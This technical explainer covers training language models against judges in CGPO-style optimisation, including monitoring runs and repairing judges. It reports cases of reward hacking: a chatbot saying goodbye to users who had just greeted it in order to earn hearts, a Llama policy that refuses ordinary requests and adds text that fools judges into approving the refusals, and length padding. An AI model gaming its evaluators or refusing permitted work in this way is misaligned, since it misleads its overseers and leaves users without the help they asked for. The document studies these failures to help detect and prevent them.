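| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase in reactions is well supported for the aggressive version and less so for the moderate one. Hearts are so rare that a million prompts yield only about 1,000 at the baseline rate. The paper's 95% confidence intervals for the increase are roughly 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and 1% to 19% for the moderate one. Both are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one user may send many.

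The paper's introduction claims that the chatbot gained these reactions "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its results contradict this. Helpfulness fell modestly by the paper's own measure, from 1.53 to 1.28. Between two responses to the same prompt, a gap of 0.25 means people would prefer the higher-scoring one about 56% of the time. Safety violations rose by 1.4 points under the moderate version and 1.3 under the aggressive one. The paper doesn't give the number of safety prompts, so it isn't clear how much of this rise could be due to chance.

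The researchers found the exploit by reading responses. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The aggressive version learned to use phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" even when the user wasn't ending the conversation. In one example, a user typed gibberish several times and the chatbot said goodbye each time. Both love-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

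The moderate version's rate of "bye" nearly tripled, although the results table lists it as showing no visible reward hacking. In an appendix example comparing the moderate version with the baseline, a user greets the chatbot, and the higher-scoring response says hello, adds that it was nice chatting, and wishes the user a wonderful day. The researchers comment that this feels like reward hacking.

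That response doesn't contain the word "bye", so a judge that searched for the word would have passed it. Blocking the word could make such farewells more common, just as the filter in the earlier example pushed the policy towards violations the judge couldn't detect. A better judge would be a language model that receives the whole conversation and checks whether the user has shown any sign of wanting to stop.

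As another remedy, the researchers suggest training on the love reward only when a response has a high helpfulness score, which would make the helpfulness model a judge with a threshold. They expect this judge to accept a farewell when the user is leaving and reject a repeated one, but they didn't test this.

Besides the problem with farewells, the love-trained chatbots might have become less accurate, but the published results can't show whether they did. The researchers found that the love model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from false ones, and they describe no factuality judge. Their table of metrics for the three versions doesn't include factual accuracy.

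### A theorem about omitted qualities

An objective that omits something a person cares about can do harm even when it measures everything it includes perfectly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for a general model in which a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them.

The state of the world is a list $x$ of $L$ numbers, called attributes. The person's utility $U(x)$ rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so only states with $C(x) \le 0$ are possible, and $C$ also rises with every attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value, or floor. The machine maximises a *proxy*, which rises with each attribute it includes and does not depend on the rest.

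The first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its floor, the machine could get a higher proxy score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none of the four can fall below zero, the best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only ad revenue and engagement quality ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1.

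The loss in this example stops at about 6 because the floor is zero. The second theorem concerns lower floors. It requires that for every level of utility $u$, the set

$$\{x : C(x) \le 0 \text{ and } U(x) \ge u\}$$

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this condition, for any level $u$, any proxy that omits an attribute, and a low enough floor on an omitted attribute, complete optimisation of the proxy eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below. Since $u$ can be any number, there is no limit to how bad the result can be. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, some incomplete proxy can be maximised without this guaranteed loss.

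In a mixture of judges, an omitted attribute is a quality that neither the reward model nor any judge measures. Adding a judge for that quality raises its minimum level, but by the logic of the first theorem, the quality would still fall to the lowest level that the judge accepts. For example, a factuality judge that checks only for the stored answer stops the policy from leaving the answer out, but gives it no incentive to get the surrounding details right.

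Language model training doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions. The qualities of a response don't always compete for the same resources, since fixing a minus sign doesn't make a solution less clear. Training also doesn't optimise the reward completely, so the theorem is a warning about extreme optimisation rather than a prediction of what 600 updates will do. With a KL penalty, two passing responses with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy. So if a quality doesn't affect the reward and is unrelated to anything that does, training towards the optimum leaves it unchanged among passing responses. The qualities at risk are those that tend to be worse in high-scoring responses, such as a willingness to continue the conversation when farewells earn hearts.

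Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first is to have the machine hold the omitted attributes at their starting values, if it can, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a gain in utility. A KL penalty has a similar purpose but limits every kind of change, including improvements. The second is for people to inspect the state at regular intervals and choose a new proxy based on what currently matters most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this works when the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the time between inspections. For a mixture of judges, the closest equivalent is to look for gaps in coverage and add judges to fill them.

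### Whether training carries over to unchecked constraints

Judges may not need to cover everything, because a policy that learns to respect some constraints may become more careful in general. The formula for the best policy can't rule this out, because it treats each prompt separately. A real policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training on one changes its behaviour on others.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested this with IFBench, a set of 300 prompts they built with 58 types of format rule, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. None of these rules appeared in training, which used the 25 types from the older benchmark IFEval and 29 new types the researchers wrote. The table shows results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model already trained with DPO.

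| Training | IFEval (rules seen in training) | IFBench (new rules) | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Format rewards only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Format rewards and a reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training with format rewards alone raised the score on new rules by 19 points. The score on familiar rules rose by only 11 points, but it started much closer to the maximum. The trained model still failed more than half of the IFBench tests, and training removed only 26% of the failures on new rules, compared with 59% on familiar ones.

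The gains also varied widely by type of rule. On IFBench, the score for rules about words rose from 7% to 48%, while the score for counting rules rose only from 45% to 53%. The researchers designed the new training rules around skills such as copying, counting and formatting, so the test rules were new but related to the training rules. Training on a greater variety of rules helped the model follow unfamiliar ones.

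In another experiment, researchers removed one category of rules from training at a time and tested the model on IFEval. The score barely changed when they left out rules about upper and lower case or certain formats, and fell most when they left out rules about length or keywords. A developer can't assume that two constraints are similar enough for one judge to cover both.

Chat quality fell sharply when the model trained on format rewards alone. Pyatkin and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well the responses answered each prompt with its format rules removed, and it rated the original model higher than the trained one.

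To counter this, the researchers added a reward model. A response that met at least some of the format rules gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7 and lost 0.5 points otherwise. This recovered most of the lost chat quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on new rules. The two runs also differed in other settings, so the reward model may not explain the whole difference. CGPO always uses a reward model alongside its judges, so extreme keyword stuffing should be less likely than in the run with format rewards alone.

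Other studies also found that training carries over between format rules. *VerIF* (2025) trained a model on five types of constraint, and the model improved clearly on most types in IFEval, including some that training hadn't covered, though the gains were larger for the types it had. The paper's full method, which checks constraints with both code and a language model judge, scored 72% on CFBench, another test of following constraints. Without the language model judge, the score was 59%.

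Ye and colleagues trained six models of up to 14 billion parameters on 7,906 instructions with constraints that code could verify. The models improved on outside benchmarks, including one with multi-turn conversations, although every training example had only one turn. Their scores on knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed about the same or improved. General ability held up better than in the study by Pyatkin and colleagues, where chat quality dropped, but Ye and colleagues didn't test open-ended chat.

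Together, these studies support a limited version of the reply. Training on varied format rules helps a model follow other format rules, though usually less well than the ones it trained on. None of the studies tested whether checking format makes a model more truthful, or whether checking mathematics makes it less likely to flatter users. Unwanted behaviors can also carry over. Meta's chatbot learned from the ends of pleasant conversations that saying goodbye earned heart reactions, and it then said goodbye to users who had just greeted it.

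### A coverage audit

A developer can look for gaps before training by checking the list of failures used to choose the judges. They can note, for each failure, which judge would catch it and on which prompts that judge runs. People outside the team can add to the list. Pyatkin and colleagues collected some of their rules by asking other users what constraints they had tried with language models.

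Here is part of an audit for CGPO, based on the judges that its paper describes.

| Failure | Judge | Where the judge runs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim in a conversation | Factuality | TriviaQA and ARC | Most general chat prompts |
| Correct answer from faulty reasoning | Final-answer check | Mathematics | The reasoning itself |
| Breaking one of five format rules | Precise instruction following | Prompts with up to three types of rule | Longer lists of rules |
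| Dangerous advice in ordinary chat | Safety | Harmful-intent prompts | General chat |
| Flattery | None | – | Every prompt |
| Ending a conversation too early | None | – | Every prompt |

The prompts column matters as much as the judge column because it shows where each judge runs. CGPO has judges for factual accuracy and dangerous content, but neither runs on most ordinary conversations.

An audit on paper can't reveal failures that nobody has imagined, so people also need to read responses that passed every judge. These reviewers should see the full prompt and answer an open question, such as "What is wrong with this response?", before they check the list of known constraints. Reviewers who only check the list are likely to miss the failures it leaves out.

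Reviewers can estimate how common missed failures are by reading a random sample of passing responses. If they read 300 and find no violations, the true rate is probably below 1%, using a 95% confidence limit. Even a rate near 1% can still be too high, because in the example at the start of this section, missed violations grew from about 1% of responses to 65%.

Reviewers should therefore also read the passing responses with the highest scores. In the earlier example, missed violations make up 1.2% of passing responses before training. If they all score higher than the good responses, they make up about a quarter of the top 5%. Reading 20 responses from that top group would give a 99.7% chance of finding at least one missed violation, while reading 100 passing responses at random would give only a 71% chance. The developer still needs the random sample, because the high-scoring one can't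 be used to estimate the overall rate of missed violations.

The results can also help the developer decide which gap to close first. For each missed failure, the developer can estimate its share of passing responses and how much higher it scores than good responses to the same prompts. The formula then roughly estimates how common the failure could become. A failure in 1% of responses with no score advantage stays near 1%. One that starts at 0.1% but scores $8\beta$ higher could reach nearly 80%, so it should usually get a judge first. Even a steady 1% rate may be too high for a failure that could cause serious harm, such as dangerous advice.

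## Watching the run and repairing the judges

A judge's error rates measured before training describe how it handles the starting policy's mistakes, but training changes which mistakes the policy makes. Suppose 75% of responses are good at the start, 20% contain violations the judge always catches, and 5% contain violations it always misses. The judge accepts 5 of every 25 bad responses, so its false acceptance rate is 20%.

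After some training, the violations that the judge catches have fallen to 2% of responses. If the violations it misses are still at 5%, it now accepts 5 out of every 7 violations, a false acceptance rate of 71%, although the judge is the same and the policy has improved. If the missed violations have grown to 30%, the rate is 94% and only 68% of responses are good. The judge passes 98% of responses in both cases, so the developer can't use its pass rate to distinguish them.

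False rejections can also increase as the policy improves, so the developer has to keep measuring both kinds of error during the run.

### What to log

Training batches contain different prompts at each step, which makes slow changes hard to see. Regularly sampling new responses to a fixed set of prompts that are never used for training makes these changes easier to spot. With 500 prompts, four responses each and a check every 20 steps, a 600-step run would produce 60,000 extra responses, about a tenth of the number of items in a CGPO run.

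The developer should record each judge's pass rate separately, before the one-failure rule combines the verdicts. A rising rate may mean that the policy is learning to follow the constraint, or only to satisfy the judge without meeting it. A sudden fall often comes from a technical fault, such as a server timing out, so the developer should also count failed calls separately.

Comparing the share of prompts that have no passing response with the share expected by chance shows whether failures are concentrated on particular prompts. If half of all responses pass and verdicts are independent, about 6% of prompts should have no pass among four responses, so a logged share of 40% indicates concentration. Those prompts may be too hard for the policy, or their stored answers and unit tests may be wrong. Reading a few of them will usually show which.

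The average reward among responses that pass the judges shows what the policy is learning from the reward model beyond meeting the judges' criteria. If this average rises but human reviewers see no improvement, the policy is probably exploiting the reward model in a way that no judge checks. The average can fall harmlessly when the policy starts to solve harder prompts, because its first clumsy solutions pass the judges but earn lower rewards.

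Response length is easy to record and often changes early, but it is ambiguous by itself because a longer answer may contain more useful material.

A *held-out judge* is one whose verdicts never affect the update. Its most useful figure is the share of responses that pass the training judge but fail the held-out one. Growth in this share is a warning, while a steady share may only mean that the held-out judge is stricter.

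Even a growing gap between two judges' scores needs checking, because the judges may react differently to a new style of writing. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored several models on medical conversations with both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Both evaluators gave Qwen3-30B-Instruct 13.1, but GPT-4.1 gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking 5.2 while gpt-oss-120b gave it 10.6. Neither model had trained against either evaluator in that study, so a gap of this size can appear without any exploitation.

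People therefore have to read some of the responses. They should read those the judges disagree on, to find out which judge is right, and those both judges pass, because both may have missed the same problem.

### An invented log

The figures below are invented. They describe a run on trivia questions with a judge that checks whether the response contains the stored answer. The held-out judge checks every claim in the response.

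| Step | Pass training judge | Pass held-out judge | Pass training judge, fail held-out | Mean reward of passing responses | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 58% | 4% | 1.0 | 120 |
| 100 | 68% | 65% | 5% | 1.3 | 130 |
| 200 | 75% | 69% | 8% | 1.5 | 150 |
| 300 | 84% | 61% | 25% | 1.6 | 240 |
| 400 | 93% | 44% | 50% | 1.7 | 390 |

The run was probably going well up to step 200, because both judges passed more responses at each check. After that, the held-out judge's approval fell by 25 points while the training judge's rose by 18, and responses became more than twice as long. Someone watching only the training judge and the reward would think that the run was still going well.

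If the held-out verdicts are correct, the training judge wrongly accepted about 10% of violations at the start (4 of 42), 26% by step 200 (8 of 31), and 89% by step 400 (50 of 56). This false acceptance rate had more than doubled before the held-out judge's approval began to fall.

The held-out judge might instead have a bias against long answers. To find out, reviewers read 50 of the answers the judges disagreed on at step 400, without seeing either verdict. If they find a false claim in 46 of them, it is fairly safe to conclude that the policy has learned to write long answers that mention the stored fact among unsupported claims, and that the training judge checks only for the stored fact. If they find false claims in only five, the held-out judge is the one that needs repair.

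### When the stronger judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled version of this comparison in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They had gpt-oss-120b, their "gold-standard" judge, score responses from 0 to 9, and used those scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while the others, the reasoning judges, wrote out their thinking first.

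The researchers then trained three small policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, using the small judges' scores as the reward. The gold-standard judge scored the trained policies on 1,000 held-out prompts. The small judges gave graded scores, with no pass-or-fail filter and no separate reward model, so the experiment tests whether judges stay reliable when policies are trained on their scores more than it tests CGPO.

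Policies trained with judges that gave a score immediately showed the pattern in the invented log. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose and then fell. A larger training judge delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did adding a KL penalty.

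With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. On these scores alone, the reasoning judges appeared to have solved the problem.

When the researchers read the responses, they found that the policy trained from Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse ordinary requests and to add text that misled the judge into approving the refusal. It did this consistently in the more than 100 examples they inspected. The gold-standard judge gave these responses high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to target the pattern.

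The trick also worked on an outside benchmark. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training, preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter policy ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on this benchmark, so the exploit doesn't appear with every starting model.

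The study also shows that a test before training can predict little. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge on 738 examples, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement before policy training | Policy's gold-standard score by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, immediate score, with a written rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Low |
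| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold-standard judge, then reinforcement learning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, trained in the same way as the row above | 89.3 | High |

The judge with the highest agreement led to reward hacking that the gold-standard judge could detect. The two 4B reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet the policies trained with them had very different results. A developer choosing between these judges could have predicted almost nothing about training from their agreement scores.

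The high scores in the last two rows are hardly a success, given what the Llama policy was writing. They may be high because a judge trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning also picks up its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to fool one can fool both. Liu and colleagues take the more favourable view that access to the stronger judge's reasoning makes a training judge more effective. Both explanations could be true. GPT-4.1's verdicts suggest that at least part of the weakness is common to language-model judges.

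### Why the evaluator must differ from the training judge

Training searches for responses that the judge accepts, including any it accepts by mistake. An evaluator that makes the same mistakes will count those responses as successes, so the evaluation misses more failures as the evaluator and judge become more alike.

CGPO's safety results have this weakness, because the safety judge came from the Llama Guard family and the classifier that counted violations was similar to Llama Guard. Xu and colleagues trained the evaluation classifier themselves, so its errors may differ somewhat from the judge's, but they don't report how often the two models agree. The results on needless refusals raise the same concern, since a fine-tuned classifier detected refusals during training and another trained classifier counted them afterwards.

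Shared blind spots could help explain why CODPO's violation rate was only 1%, compared with 3% for PPO, which trained without the safety judge. They probably don't explain CRPG's 5% rate, because exploiting them would lower the measured rate. The favourable safety results are therefore less certain than the unfavourable one.

Using a model from another company as the evaluator helps, but GPT-4.1's mistakes on Arena-Hard-V2 show that this isn't enough. An evaluator that works differently is better. For code, the developer can write unit tests that the training judge never used. For safety and factual accuracy, people need to label a sample.

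Wang and colleagues took several of these precautions. They used a Qwen model as the training judge, GPT-4.1 to produce the main results, and gpt-oss-120b for everyday testing. They compared gpt-oss-120b's verdicts with a physician's on 60 cases, chosen because the language models often disagreed about them, and the two agreed on 79.6% of the individual criteria. Developers can use an agreement rate like this to decide how far to trust the cheaper evaluator between human reviews, but the rate will go out of date as the policy changes.

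A held-out judge gradually loses its independence if the developer keeps using it to choose checkpoints and settings. Those choices favour whatever the judge rates highly, even though its verdicts are never used to update the model. The final evaluation should use labels or tests that had no role in those choices.

### Length, entropy and strict filtering

ORBIT, by Wang and colleagues, trains a small model for medical conversations against a checklist of about 12 criteria written for each case, each of which adds or subtracts points. Its filters remove material that offers little to learn from. One drops criteria the model already meets, another drops prompts it already handles well, and a third skips groups of responses that all earn nearly the same reward. CGPO's filter instead rejects individual responses, but both methods can leave too little data for the update.

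Without the filters on criteria and prompts, the average response grew from about 560 tokens at step 50 to 2,288 at the end of training. The strictest filter on criteria, which kept only those that the starting model met less than 25% of the time, cut the final length by 22% to 1,794 tokens, which is still long.

The researchers call this growth in answer length "length-hacking", meaning that the policy pads its answers to look thorough. Some of the extra text must have been useful, because the unfiltered model's score on the hardest part of HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, rose from 7.2 to 20.2. On the same benchmark, ORBIT models improved greatly on completeness but got worse on communication quality. The developer could not have detected either change by tracking length alone.

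The log also recorded the policy's *entropy*, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens. When entropy is low, repeated samples from the same prompt look alike and tend to get the same verdict, so the update has no differences in verdict to learn from. In the unfiltered run, entropy fell from about 0.66 to a minimum near step 260. The researchers used that minimum as a signal to restart from the latest checkpoint with the sampling temperature raised by 10%, so that less likely tokens would be sampled more often. In a larger run with about 8,000 dialogues, restarting raised the score from 25.9 to 27.3.

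The evidence is mixed on whether strict filtering leaves too little signal for the update. Over roughly the first 318 steps, the strictest criteria filter widened the average range between the highest and lowest rewards from 2.23 to 4.30. The researchers take this as evidence that the filter concentrates the training signal, but the final scores are less encouraging.

| Filter | Material kept | Score |
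|---|---|---|
| None | 2,082 prompts and 25,020 criteria | 20.2 |
| Criteria met less than 75% of the time | 14,411 criteria | 19.9 |
| Criteria met less than 50% of the time | 12,352 criteria | 17.9 |
| Criteria met less than 25% of the time | 10,055 criteria | 18.7 |
| Prompts with an average score up to 0.75 | 1,403 prompts | 19.7 |
| Prompts with an average score up to 0.5 | 701 prompts | 14.5 |

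No filtered version beat the unfiltered one, although the paper's text describes filtering criteria as a consistent improvement. The moderate filters reduced performance only slightly and made training faster. The run with the strictest prompt filter did much worse, but it lasted only 110 steps, compared with 320 for the unfiltered run, which may explain part of the gap.

In a CGPO run, the developer should log how many different prompts contribute to each update, as well as the range of rewards. CODPO and CRRAFT can skip a prompt when none of its responses pass the judges, so a strict judge could leave them training on a small and unusually easy part of the data. The rewards could still vary widely in that case, because their range shows only that responses differ.

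### The compute that judges need

Judging can take as much computing power as training. Liu and colleagues used 32 A100 graphics processors to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. A full run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or 7,680 processor-hours. ORBIT also used four of its eight processors for the judge.

Much of the compute goes into generating a reasoning judge's text. The 8-billion-parameter judge generated an average of 982 tokens of reasoning in its most thorough version, 200 in a medium version and 43 in the shortest. The two shorter versions agreed less with the gold-standard judge, and policies trained with the shortest showed more severe reward hacking. CGPO's language-model judges compare the probabilities of two tokens and generate no text, so each verdict takes much less compute.

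Comparing responses in pairs takes even more compute. Scoring eight responses separately takes eight judgments, but comparing each one with all the others takes at least 28. Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long on the same hardware.

A developer can save money by running the expensive judge only on the monitoring prompts. Keeping it out of training also preserves its independence.

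### Choosing a repair

Changing a threshold is the easiest repair. If the log stores the judge's probabilities, the developer can test a new threshold on old responses without running any model. A higher threshold helps only if the judge gave lower pass probabilities to the responses it wrongly accepted than to those it rightly accepted. A policy trained against a judge for hundreds of steps may well produce violations that the judge passes with a probability of 0.99. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would then reject more good responses while still letting the exploit through.

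Rewriting the judge takes more thought but little compute. In the invented log, the developer would switch to a factuality template that covers every claim. The developer should test the new version on the disagreements from step 400 and on the original labelled sample, in case the change introduced false rejections. Rewriting doesn't always work, as the repeated attempts to fix the gold-standard judge's instructions show.

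Retraining requires new labels, especially for the responses that fooled the judge. Based on the training times Liu and colleagues report, one of their reasoning judges took roughly 800 to 1,500 processor-hours to train, or 10% to 20% of a full policy run. Most of that time went to the reinforcement learning stage, which mainly helped by cutting malformed verdicts from between 5% and 10% to under 1%. A judge that only picks between two fixed tokens could probably skip that stage. Retraining can also make a judge easier to exploit, a tendency Huang and colleagues found in the fine-tuned mathematics checkers they tested.

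Adding a judge makes sense when the existing one works as intended and the failure lies outside its constraint. The new judge will also reject some acceptable responses, and it must run on every response it covers. The held-out judge is the obvious candidate because it has already detected the problem. But once its verdicts affect the update, the policy can learn to exploit it too, so the developer needs another held-out judge.

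After any of these repairs, the developer has to choose which version of the policy to continue from. Rolling back to step 200 in the invented log would discard half of the 400 steps completed. Continuing from step 400 might also work, because 43% of responses there still pass both judges. If those passes were spread evenly across prompts, about 89% of prompts would have at least one response among four that passes both. In the Llama run, where the exploit had taken over, almost no prompts would, so rolling back would be the only practical choice. Rolling back requires an earlier checkpoint, and the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes per checkpoint at two bytes per parameter.

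Rolling back without repairing the judge only postpones the problem, because the policy is likely to learn to exploit the same weakness again. If no repair is ready, the developer can stop the run early and keep the checkpoint that did best on the held-out judge and in human review. In a run with several tasks, stopping early gives up any later gains on the unaffected tasks. The developer could instead set the affected task's weight to zero and continue training on the others, but would still have to monitor the affected task because all the tasks share the same parameters.
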